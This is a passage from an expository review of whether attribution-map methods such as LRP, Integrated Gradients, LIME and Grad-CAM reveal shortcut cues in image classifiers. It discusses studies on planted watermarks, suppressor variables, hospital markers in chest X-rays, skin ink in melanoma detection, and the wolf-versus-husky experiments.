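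In a second study, Clark and colleagues planted a diffuse cue. They took 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles and stored them as hue, lightness and saturation instead of red, green and blue. For the confounded training set, they darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. For the balanced set, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. In the baseline set, every picture had the same distribution of lightness.

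The networks relied on this cue even more than the others had on the watermark. Those trained on confounded data scored 0.968 on confounded test pictures but 0.643 on balanced ones.

No region of the picture carries the cue, so the team measured attribution by channel rather than by place, dividing the attribution on lightness by the average for the three channels. Darkness indicated an animal as reliably as brightness indicated a vehicle, so a map that reflected the confounded networks' reliance on lightness should have given it more weight in both kinds of picture. Four of the methods gave it more weight in bright pictures and less in dark ones, whichever data the network had learned from. The exception was deconvolution, which gave lightness slightly more weight in both dark and bright pictures for the confounded networks and showed no visible difference for the other networks.

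Even this partial success depended on knowing the cue beforehand, because the team could measure attribution to lightness only by giving it its own channel. An ordinary heatmap merges the channels, so it shows where attribution falls but not which channel it came from.

### Suppressor variables

Even a method that ignored visual prominence completely could highlight a feature that is not a shortcut, because the feature may be a suppressor variable. A suppressor variable has no statistical association with the label but still improves predictions, because a model can use it to remove noise from another feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease linked to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model predicts the disease better if it adjusts each reading for the patient's age.

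Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, reduce the problem to two features. The label $z$ is either +1 or −1. The first feature is the label plus noise, $x_1 = z + \eta$, and the second is the noise alone, $x_2 = \eta$. If the noise is also +1 or −1, independently of the label, there are four equally likely cases:

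| Label $z$ | Noise $\eta$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_1 - x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

On its own, $x_2$ is useless for predicting the label, since it is +1 half the time for either label. A model that uses only $x_1$ is always right when $x_1$ is 2 or −2 but no better than chance when it is 0, so its accuracy is 75 percent. A model that computes $x_1 - x_2$ is always right. Its weights are 1 and −1, so a gradient map gives the two features attributions of equal magnitude. Multiplying the gradient by the input makes the second case even worse, because $x_1$ contributes 0 and $x_2$ contributes +1, which assigns the entire output to the feature that is useless on its own.

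Wilming and colleagues also derive the general case, in which both features contain normally distributed noise with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. The weights of the best possible classifier satisfy

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

The second feature, $x_2$, therefore gets no weight only if the two noises are uncorrelated, and it can get more weight than the informative feature if its own noise is small. Most of the analysed methods assign importance to $x_2$. Pattern is an exception. It scores a feature by its covariance with the model's output, which is zero for $x_2$ in the four cases above, but it needs a whole dataset as well as the model.

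A watermark can be a suppressor if it covers part of the animal. When a translucent logo lies over a dog's ear, a network that detects the logo's shape can correct for it and recover the ear. The balanced networks may do some of this, in which case part of the attribution on the watermark would reflect real use. This is unlikely to be the main cause of the attribution, though, because the clean networks could not have learned to remove watermarks and still gave the watermark the most attribution.

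One can defend a method that highlights suppressors. *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, a 2020 paper on Shapley values, another way of dividing credit among features, distinguishes applicants who want a different decision, and so need to know what the model responds to, from scientists who want to know which features are related to the outcome. $x_2$ belongs on a map made for the first purpose. Someone looking for shortcuts needs both kinds of information, because "correcting" a network that uses the watermark only to cancel its interference with other features may well make the network worse.

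Suppressors also complicate intervention tests. In the second case, the model's output is +1. Changing $x_2$ alone from −1 to +1 flips the output to −1, as if $x_2$ had decided the label. Changing the noise itself moves both features, $x_1$ from 0 to 2 and $x_2$ from −1 to +1, and the output stays at +1. Pixel flipping, a standard check of attribution maps that deletes highlighted pixels and measures the loss in performance, is like changing $x_2$ alone, and Wilming and colleagues show that it also assigns importance to suppressors. Pasting a whole watermark onto a photograph is like changing the noise, because the logo and the fur beneath it change together, as they did in the training pictures.

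### Objections

The developers of these methods do not seem to have replied to the watermark study directly, but some have answered earlier criticism of the same kind. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) reported that networks with random weights produce maps much like those of trained networks. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied in a note defending Integrated Gradients, which they had helped to develop. They traced the similarity to the analysis, which ignored the signs of the scores and included pixels that matched the black baseline and so scored zero for any network. Such pixels made up nearly 80 percent of a typical picture of a digit. Once they restored the signs, the correlation between the maps fell to zero.

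Clark and colleagues also take absolute values, which is probably the study's most serious weakness. A confounded network should count the watermark as evidence for "dog" and against "cat", while a balanced network shouldn't favour either, so signed maps might separate the two better than the published figures do. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* gives an example in which the transparency of a watermark on photographs of faces depended on whether the person was smiling, and a bold watermark received strongly positive relevance for "Smiling". But the signs don't remove the problem entirely. When Sundararajan and Taly kept the absolute values but left out the black pixels, the correlation settled at about 0.4. They explain that Integrated Gradients multiplies by the image, which is the same for both networks. They also concede that nobody knows how well viewers can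 interpret the difference in signs.

Developers of LRP have argued that maps from different networks should look somewhat alike. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) randomized only the upper layers of a network. If the lower layers don't respond to a lake surface or a lawn, the layers above them can't either, so a correct map must leave those areas dark both before and after randomization. The cat and dog networks may likewise all have learned similar edge detectors in their lower layers. But this would explain only why a watermark activates those layers, not why it gets so much attribution when the balanced networks' performance hardly depends on it. Binder and colleagues also point out that LRP does well on tests that blur the highlighted regions and measure the change in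 output. These tests again edit some pixels in isolation, so they can count suppressors as important.

The figure of 2 to 3 percent also understates how sensitive the maps are to training. It covers both watermarked and clean pictures, and the difference in training can hardly affect the watermark score of a clean picture. In a rough calculation for watermarked pictures only, based on the published averages and standard errors, the difference between confounded and balanced training explains about 20 percent of the variance for LRP-αβ and 10 to 15 percent for Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε. So the maps contain some information about what the networks learned.

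The horse photographs contradict the strongest version of the prominence explanation, that an artifact's appearance alone determines the map. On the same picture, LRP highlighted the tag for the Fisher vector classifier but not for the neural network. The two models differ in design and LRP has to treat them differently, so the comparison is imperfect. But the watermark study covers only one small network design and no Fisher vector classifier.

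The team also left every method at its default settings. They argue that tuning a method to highlight known features requires having the answers in advance, and that the tuned method might miss features the annotators didn't know about. That seems right for discovery, but someone who only wants to confirm a suspected watermark could reasonably tune the method first. There is also little dispute that suppressors cause problems for attribution methods. Klaus-Robert Müller, one of LRP's developers, co-authored *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), in which many popular methods performed poorly on data that contained suppressors.

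### What to do with a highlighted watermark

An auditor normally has one network and no controls to compare it with. With LRP-αβ, the watermark's average was 2.11 for networks that used it as a shortcut, 1.77 for networks trained with it when it gave no clue to the label, and 3.18 for networks trained without it. An auditor could not tell from a single map which kind of network produced it. The map is still useful because it directs the auditor to a logo they may not have noticed.

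The next step is to add and remove the logo, as with the horse tag, but on many pictures of both classes. If the scores barely change, the logo was only prominent or the network has learned to discount it. Adding the logo may also change the scores of a network trained without it, so the auditor should check whether the logo is correlated with one label in the training data before calling it a shortcut.

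## Markers in chest X-rays and ink on skin

Medical images often contain markers from routine care, so researchers don't have to plant them. Radiographers put a metal letter beside the patient to tell left from right, and doctors outline a suspicious mole in ink before a surgeon removes it. Three studies of such marks describe some of the best-known shortcuts in medicine. In all three, the investigators had some reason to suspect a shortcut before they computed a map, but only in the ink study did they name the exact cue in advance.

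### Metal tokens and pneumonia

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested whether networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays still work at hospitals that supplied no training data. They used 112,120 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2 percent of the NIH images and 1.0 percent of those from Indiana. The team suggests two reasons for the high rate at Mount Sinai. Most of its images came from portable scanners, which the hospital used for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The labelling software also used a looser standard there, counting pneumonia whenever a radiologist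 mentioned it as a possibility.

The first sign of trouble was a drop in AUROC at other hospitals.

| Trained on | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | Both combined | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Networks trained at one of the two large hospitals did significantly worse at the other. Their lower scores in Indiana could be due to chance, because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia.

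The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the combined test set but much less on either half. AUROC compares X-rays in pairs, and many pairs in the combined set come from different hospitals. In a rough calculation from the published prevalences, about 73 percent of the pairs match a Mount Sinai X-ray with pneumonia against an NIH X-ray without it. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gets all of these pairs right. Zech and colleagues tested this rule, and it scored 0.861 without using the images. The network did no better within either hospital than the 0.815 it scored in Indiana, so the fall from 0.931 is largely a sign that the combined score was inflated.

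To test whether networks exploit such differences, the team built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from each hospital and pneumonia in 5 percent of patients overall. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | Both combined | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
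| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

With balanced training data, the networks did equally well on images from the two hospitals and on images from elsewhere. As the imbalance between the hospitals grew, the networks did better on the combined test set, but their scores on the Indiana images stayed below the score with balanced data. This is strong evidence that they used the hospital as a cue when it helped. The experiment can't show how they recognized a hospital, because it changed only the training data and not the images themselves.

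The activation maps address that question, and it is easy to miss that they don't explain any of the pneumonia networks. After the pneumonia tests, the team trained a separate network to name the hospital. It was right for more than 99.9 percent of the NIH and Mount Sinai images and 95.6 percent of the Indiana ones. Its last convolutional layer divides the image into 7 × 7 cells, and each cell $(i,j)$ contributes a score $Y_{ij}$ for each hospital. The team calculated how confidently each cell on its own would identify an NIH image:

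$$P_{ij} = \frac{e^{Y_{ij}^{\text{NIH}}}}{e^{Y_{ij}^{\text{NIH}}} + e^{Y_{ij}^{\text{Mount Sinai}}} + e^{Y_{ij}^{\text{Indiana}}}}$$

In a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of 35.7 of the 49 cells reached 95 percent, and no image had fewer than 21 such cells, so a plain map would have highlighted most of a typical image. To make individual features visible, the team subtracted the other hospitals' scores from the NIH score in each cell, then subtracted the image's average. On some images, this made the radiographer's metal token stand out in a corner. The published heatmap of a token therefore omits the evidence common to the whole image.

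Zech and colleagues conclude that the network could identify the hospital without the token, since most regions of the image indicated it. The map alone doesn't fully establish this. Each cell in the last layer draws on an area of the image much wider than itself, so a token could influence the scores of neighbouring cells. Testing the network with the tokens covered would have been more decisive, but the team didn't do this. It is therefore unknown how much the token contributed to recognizing the hospital, and its contribution to the pneumonia scores is even less certain. The other possible cues they mention are subtle differences in how hospitals take, process and compress X-rays, and the map doesn't distinguish between them.

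The same study made a second finding without using attribution maps. Another network identified whether portable Mount Sinai X-rays came from the inpatient wards or the emergency department, with no mistakes on 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, at 41.1 percent against 32.8 percent. The team later learned that the departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the hospital stored the emergency department's images with inverted colours and distinctive text. These differences "only became apparent to us after manual image review." Inverted colours are easy to name, but they affect the whole image rather than one part of it.

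The paper uses its maps to illustrate what a network can detect, and it calls heatmaps an inexact way to find out what drives a prediction.

### Letters and arrows on COVID-19 X-rays

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, suspected a problem with the data used to build COVID-19 detectors. Many developers had taken all their positive X-rays from one source and all their negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. The team also knew about the metal tokens in the pneumonia study.

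DeGrave and colleagues imitated these developers with a first dataset of 408 positive X-rays, mostly cropped from figures in scientific publications, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. They hoped a second dataset would be cleaner, since its 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative X-rays all came from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on either dataset had an AUROC of about 0.99 on new images from the same dataset, but only 0.76 or 0.70 on images from the other one. Since 0.5 is chance, the networks lost roughly half their advantage over guessing.

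The team then considered other explanations for the drop. Simpler models had the same problem, so the size of the network wasn't the cause. The drop also remained when the team counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They checked this because X-rays in publications might show unusually clear signs of disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests.

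Only then did they look for the specific shortcuts, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, which interviewed two of the researchers. Their attribution method, Expected Gradients, extends Integrated Gradients by replacing the single baseline with many real images. The score of pixel $i$ is

$$\phi_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x',\alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

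where $x'$ is a random COVID-negative image from the training data and $\alpha$ a random number between 0 and 1. Unlike with a black baseline, a black corner can score highly here if other X-rays are brighter in that corner.

The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the letters for left and right, which differed in style between the sources, and arrows that only the images from publications contained. For one positive X-ray, the map was brightest in the bottom corners, and for another it highlighted only the diaphragm. Radiologists don't routinely use the diaphragm to look for COVID-19, so the team suspects differences in the patient's posture or in the direction of the X-ray beam. That is a reasonable guess, but the map only shows a location, so the network could be responding to the diaphragm's height, its sharpness or something else.

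The team therefore tried a method that alters the images instead of scoring locations in them. They trained two generative networks, one to make negative X-rays look positive and one to do the reverse. Each had to produce images that a separate network couldn't distinguish from real ones, and applying one after the other had to restore the original X-ray. The translated images had clearer or cloudier lungs, consistent with a real sign of disease, but also different letters and different brightness at the borders. The classifiers usually assigned these images to the new class, which shows that the changes together were enough to alter the predictions, but not how much each one contributed. Because the generative networks learned from the datasets and not from the classifiers, their changes alone show only which differences a classifier could use.

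To test one cue, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the letters between a positive and a negative X-ray. In the pair they show, the log odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from −13.86 to −0.01, which raised the probability from about one in a million to almost 50 percent. For the positive image, the log odds fell from 10.00 to 4.37. Despite that large drop, the probability was still nearly 99 percent, so something other than the letter must have supported the prediction. When they moved the shoulders of a negative X-ray to the top corners, where shoulders tend to be in positive ones, its log odds rose from −11.24 to −4.77, which is still a probability below 1 percent.

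As a control, the team swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size as the letter. None of these swaps lowered the positive image's score as much as swapping the letter did. For the negative image, the reported p-value of 0.005 implies that four random swaps raised the score more than swapping the letter did. Those four patches may have overlapped the letter or contained an unidentified cue.

The edits make it very likely that the networks relied on the letters, but they don't measure how much of the lost AUROC the letters explain. To measure that, researchers would have to cover or exchange the letters throughout both test sets and recalculate the AUROC. Some of the performance that remained on external data may also come from shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the beam at new hospitals too, and that the two datasets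 shared some differences in positioning. They conclude that genuine signs of disease account for only a minority of the networks' performance. This is plausible, but it relies on adding an unmeasured amount to the half that disappeared on external data.

The paper claims far more for explanation methods than the pneumonia study did. It argues that an external test can miss shortcuts common to several hospitals, and that "explainable AI should be seen as a prerequisite to clinical deployment." The first point is well supported, but a map is a weak safeguard against the paper's own examples, sex and beam direction, because they affect the whole chest and a viewer may mistake the highlighted anatomy for a sign of disease. The paper also says that Expected Gradients provably gives importance to important pixels, but a map with this guarantee can still highlight a suppressor variable.

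Later work found cues in such data that have no location in the image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, a 2023 study, used networks that each respond to one kind of cue. If such a detector can tell positive from negative X-rays, the dataset contains that cue as a shortcut. The detectors found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early open collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. This shows that models could have used these shortcuts, but not that any particular COVID-19 model did. The researchers had to think of sharpness and contrast before building detectors for them.

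### Ink on skin

Doctors mark skin lesions with gentian violet, a blue-purple dye. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested their suspicion that this ink might affect a network that diagnoses melanoma from magnified photographs of the skin. The network was already certified as a medical device for the European market. The study covered 130 lesions, of which 107 were harmless moles and 23 were melanomas.

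The ink raised the network's melanoma scores, so the network mistook more harmless moles for melanomas. Its specificity, the share of harmless moles it correctly cleared, fell significantly. Winkler and colleagues also computed plain gradient maps and report that these linked the blue markings to the higher false-positive rate. The maps served as confirmation, since the team had chosen the cue before the study began and the comparison of marked and unmarked lesions would have revealed the effect without any map.

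Ink explains the measured gap here much better than markers do in the X-ray studies, because this study defines the gap as the difference that ink makes. The network's errors on unmarked lesions may have other causes, including other shortcuts, but the study was not designed to find those causes.

The comparison also can't show why the network reacted to ink. Doctors tend to mark lesions that worry them, so the network may have learned from its training data to associate ink with melanoma. Or the ink may have been unfamiliar and disturbed the output, as the watermark did for the clean cat and dog networks. The advice in the title of Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019) applies in either case.

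### What the investigators suspected before the map

| Study | Suspicion before the map | What the map added | What the intervention changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zech and colleagues | Networks use the hospital | Tokens as one of many signs of the hospital | Pneumonia rate at each hospital in the training data |
| DeGrave and colleagues | Networks use differences between data sources | Letters, arrows, corners, diaphragm and shoulders | Letters and shoulder position in single images |
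| Winkler and colleagues | Ink raises melanoma scores | A link between the ink and the false alarms | Presence of ink |

The two X-ray studies fall between discovery and confirmation. The investigators already believed that the networks used something other than disease, and the maps showed them where to look. This was useful because a drop in AUROC alone wouldn't have led them to try editing a letter on the image. But their suspicion also gave them reason to keep looking until they found something. An auditor with data from only one hospital has no failed external test to prompt a longer search and may well accept a map that mostly highlights lungs.

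The published order of events also deserves some caution. Zech and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote no analysis plan in advance, which makes their account of what they added later more credible. But they don't say whether anyone on the team had thought of the tokens before seeing them on a map. Radiologists see these tokens every day, so it would be surprising if nobody had.

Because a cue enters this record only after someone has seen and named it, the record can't show how common invisible cues are.

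### Removing a pacemaker from an X-ray

Removing a device that overlaps the heart and lungs is harder than swapping a letter or adding ink. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, European Conference on Computer Vision, 2024) presents a way to remove such devices with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step.

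To remove a pacemaker, the method first adds a moderate amount of noise to the X-ray. As the diffusion model takes the noise away again, a separate classifier that detects pacemakers steers it towards an image without one, and a penalty keeps the result close to the original. Halfway through, the method starts to compare the cleaned-up image $\bar{x}$ with the original $x_0$. It builds a mask $M$ that is 1 where the two clearly differ and 0 elsewhere, and restores the original pixels outside it:

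$$\bar{x}' = M\,\bar{x} + (1 - M)\,x_0$$

The investigator then gives both images to the disease classifier being tested. In one example, removing the pacemaker from the image lowered the predicted probability of disease from 0.80 to 0.19. A SmoothGrad map of the same X-ray had highlighted an area that included the pacemaker without singling it out.

Weng and colleagues tested the method on classifiers whose reliance on a device or object they could control. For each disease, they built training sets in which 100, 75 or 50 percent of the diseased patients had the device or object, as did 0, 25 or 50 percent of the other patients, respectively. At 50 percent, its presence does not help predict the disease. The AUROC columns show results on test images with the same proportions as the training set and on test images with balanced proportions. The last two columns show the average change in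 the predicted probability of disease.

| Disease and object | Diseased with object | AUROC, same proportions | AUROC, balanced | Fall after removal | Rise after addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 100% | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| | 75% | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| | 50% | 0.72 | 0.73 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Collapsed lung, chest drain | 100% | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
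| | 75% | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| | 50% | 0.70 | 0.71 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Malignant skin lesion, ruler | 100% | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| | 75% | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| | 50% | 0.87 | 0.85 | −0.04 | 0.03 |

The pacemaker results are convincing because the effect of the edit grows with the correlation in the training data and averages about zero without it. The chest drain results are harder to explain. With a perfect correlation, the classifier's AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.65 on balanced images, yet removing drains lowered its predictions by only 0.04 on average. The edit may have left traces of the drain, or the classifier may have relied partly on something else that patients with drains have in common. Drawing a drain into an X-ray had a much larger effect, so testing in both directions was worthwhile.

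Individual predictions also changed when the object had been useless for prediction in training. For pacemakers, the average absolute change was 0.12 for the balanced classifier and 0.36 for the most biased one. To interpret a change of 0.12 in a single model, an auditor would need to know how much the edit itself disturbs the output. The diffusion model may also have learned that pacemakers go with enlarged hearts, so it may shrink the heart when it removes the pacemaker. Weng and colleagues tried to prevent this by training the pacemaker detector only on diseased patients and by using the mask.

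They specified every object before the experiment, and the detector needs labelled examples of each one for training. The method tests reliance better than inspecting maps does, but someone still has to identify the suspected shortcut first. They say they designed it for localized shortcuts. To remove a blur or a change of contrast, the mask would have to cover the entire image, so it would no longer protect any part of it. They suggest that the method could be modified to handle such cues.

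### Searching for artifacts inside the network

In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) aim to find artifacts without specifying in advance which ones to look for. With their framework, Reveal2Revise, they look for unusual behaviour in a trained model, ask experts whether it is legitimate, correct the model if it isn't, and test it again.

SpRAy can find unusual behaviour by grouping heatmaps. To make it less dependent on position, Pahde and colleagues also applied it to relevance inside the network. LRP assigns relevance to each internal channel, which responds to some learned pattern, and they kept only each channel's highest value across the image. Two images can then match even if the pattern appears in different places.

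They compared the two versions on a network that recognizes melanoma. Pictures with a black circular frame formed a group in both versions because the frame is always in the same place. Pictures with a ruler formed a group when they compared channels but were scattered when they compared heatmaps. A person might still have spotted the ruler on a single heatmap.

The team also grouped the channels themselves and looked for outliers. They found channels that responded to rulers, white hair and a bluish tint. The last two are the closest thing to discoveries in the study, because neither was on its list of artifacts. That list contained cues the team had planted and objects researchers already knew were common in the datasets, such as band-aids, rulers, skin markings and pacemakers. The framework needs experts to interpret findings like the bluish tint. Dermatologists count a blue-white veil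 over a lesion among the signs of melanoma, so the channel could reflect sound medical reasoning, a camera setting or both.

Once someone has recognized an artifact in a few pictures, the framework can find more. It trains a linear classifier on the network's internal activations $a(x)$ to separate pictures with the artifact from those without it. The classifier's weights give a direction $h$, and each new picture gets the score

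$$s = h^\top a(x)$$

A person then checks the pictures with the highest scores. For rulers and pacemakers, some of these pictures contained the artifact even though the existing labels had missed it. LRP can also show where in a picture the score comes from. For the planted microscope frame, it highlighted only the edge of the circle, not the whole black area, so even a correct map may show less of an artifact than a person would outline.

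Searching for outliers can miss the most serious shortcuts. If a model uses an artifact in most pictures of a class, that behaviour is normal for the model and may not stand out. Pahde and colleagues saw this when a timestamp was planted in images of the digestive tract and static in heart recordings. They recommend also examining a model's typical strategies, which gives the experts more to review.

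Their hardest image cue was brightness. The team brightened chest X-rays of patients with enlarged hearts and trained networks on the altered data. The networks relied on the change, as their accuracy fell when the team brightened X-rays from every class. The map of channels didn't show the cue clearly, but grouping the X-rays with SpRAy revealed it easily. So relevance scores can contain information about a diffuse cue even when no region of a heatmap corresponds to it. The team knew what the group meant because they had planted the cue, but an auditor would have to notice that its X-rays were slightly too bright. The paper reports how much of the relevance fell on each of the other planted image artifacts, but it gives no figure for brightness because the team considers it impossible to localize.

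## Snow behind wolves and cues on the object itself

A cue can have a clear location and still be hard to identify if it is a property of the object the model should be using. Snow in photographs of wolves is much easier to identify because it lies beside the animal. Snow is a semantic shortcut, which is a cue that forms a meaningful part of the scene or object rather than a mark left by equipment or software.

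### A classifier built to fail

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* and tested it on photographs of wolves and huskies. They picked 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They then trained a simple linear classifier on features from an early layer of Google's Inception network. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. They trained this bad classifier deliberately, to see whether people would notice the fault.

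The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions but without explanations. Eight predictions were correct, and the two errors were a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the same questions. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow, the background or something equivalent.

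| | Before LIME | After LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The researchers had planted the shortcut without telling the students, and at least 13 of them named it only after seeing the explanations. That is a large change, but the study had no control group. Everyone looked at the same ten pictures twice, and some students may have noticed the snow because they looked again. The pictures also made the cue unusually easy to find, since both errors pointed to it, and nearly half the students had named it without any map.

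### Where a model looks and what it uses there

The classifier also responded to light backgrounds, so it may have used brightness rather than snow. The highlighted patches can't show which it used. This hardly matters to an auditor, because neither cue is part of the animal. Heavy use of the background is suspicious in either case, so the location of the patches is enough to flag a possible problem.

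This reasoning fails if the wrong cue is the animal's colour, pose, size, shape or fur texture. The right cue is also on the animal, so the map highlights the animal in both cases, and an auditor would probably find that reassuring.

A classifier that has to tell kit foxes from red foxes could sensibly use ear size, because kit foxes have much larger ears for their size. Suppose all the training photographs of kit foxes come from a sunny desert, where the light makes their ears look pale and there is sand behind them. One classifier could then use only large ears, a second only pale ears, and a third only sand. Each gives a "kit fox" score of 2 if its cue is visible and 0 if it isn't.

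| Cue | Original picture | Ears hidden | Background hidden | Ears darkened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large ears | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Pale ears | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Sand | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

In LIME's linear model, let $v_{\text{ears}}$ and $v_{\text{background}}$ be 1 if the patch is visible and 0 if it is hidden. For both classifiers that use the ears, the fit is

$$\text{score} = 2\,v_{\text{ears}} + 0\,v_{\text{background}}$$

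so their maps are identical, although only the first classifier would recognize a kit fox in the shade. The map for the third classifier highlights the sand, and anyone can see that something is wrong. Darkening the ears separates the first two, but an auditor would have to suspect their brightness before making that edit.

A finer map, such as a gradient map, might conceivably distinguish the two classifiers by following the outline of the ears for one and filling their interior for the other. The reader would then need to know which pattern goes with which property, and edges can attract attribution for reasons unrelated to the task, as they did in the watermark experiments. Maps are more useful if the right and wrong properties belong to different parts of the object, such as the ears and the tail.

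The problem also occurs in real datasets. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) describes a method that separately maps the contributions of shortcuts and task-relevant evidence. The paper applies it to five datasets, including faces, chest X-rays and skin lesions. In some combinations of dataset and model, the two contributions were entangled in the same parts of the image.

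Overlap also makes shortcuts harder to correct. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) compares training methods that use explanations to steer a classifier towards the right evidence. It measures accuracy when only the foreground or only the shortcut is available. The results suggest that a model's reliance on a shortcut is easiest to reduce when the shortcut can be isolated from the foreground. An auditor who finds that a model relies on snow in the background therefore has a better chance of fixing the problem than one who finds that it relies on the object's colour.

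### Learning to predict a classifier

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, repeated the wolf and husky test with the control groups that the original lacked. They measured whether people could predict the classifier's output on new pictures, rather than asking whether people trusted it. Someone who understands that the classifier labels snowy pictures "wolf" should be able to predict its output even when it is wrong.

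The researchers collected data from 1,150 people on the paid-task website Amazon Mechanical Turk and analysed about 240 of them for each of three problems. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the classifier's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new pictures. One group saw no maps. Six groups each saw maps from one attribution method while studying, but not during the test. A control group saw maps of visual prominence made without the classifier, to test whether any coloured overlay made people pay more attention.

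The first problem used a classifier biased in the same way as the original. It had misclassified half the pictures, so participants couldn't succeed just by recognizing the animal. In the second, a network sorted leaves into two plant families. The researchers chose families that people could not separate by overall leaf shape, which left cues such as the veins and edges. The third problem was to predict when a standard ImageNet network would confuse kit foxes with red foxes, and the network had misclassified half of those pictures too.

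The team's score for a method is based on the ratio

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P(\text{correct prediction after } K \text{ examples with maps})}{P(\text{correct prediction after } K \text{ examples without maps})}$$

With Grad-CAM, for example, participants predicted the wolf classifier correctly 77.6 percent of the time after the first round, against 55.7 percent without maps, a ratio of 1.39. These are the scores over all three rounds:

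| Maps shown | Wolf or husky | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM, occlusion (which hides parts of the picture in turn) and SmoothGrad helped significantly with wolves. The control maps didn't, so greater attention can't explain the improvement. This supports the original study's claim that maps help people find the snow. No method helped with foxes.

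Maps can help with cues on the object as well as in the background. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped participants significantly with leaves, where everything the network could sensibly use was on the leaf itself. A map that highlights the edge of a leaf and leaves the middle dark rules out many of the possible properties. The overall effect was smaller than for wolves, perhaps partly because participants without maps already did quite well.

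Colin and colleagues considered three explanations for the failure on foxes, and the one that fit was visual similarity. They measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes would look to a person, and found that maps were less useful when the regions looked more alike. Snow and grass are easy to tell apart, but if the map highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, the viewer still doesn't know whether the network uses their width, their tips or something else. The other two explanations were that the maps were less faithful to the network, which a standard deletion test didn't show, and that they were too complicated to read. Complexity, estimated from how well the maps compressed as image files, didn't account for the failure.

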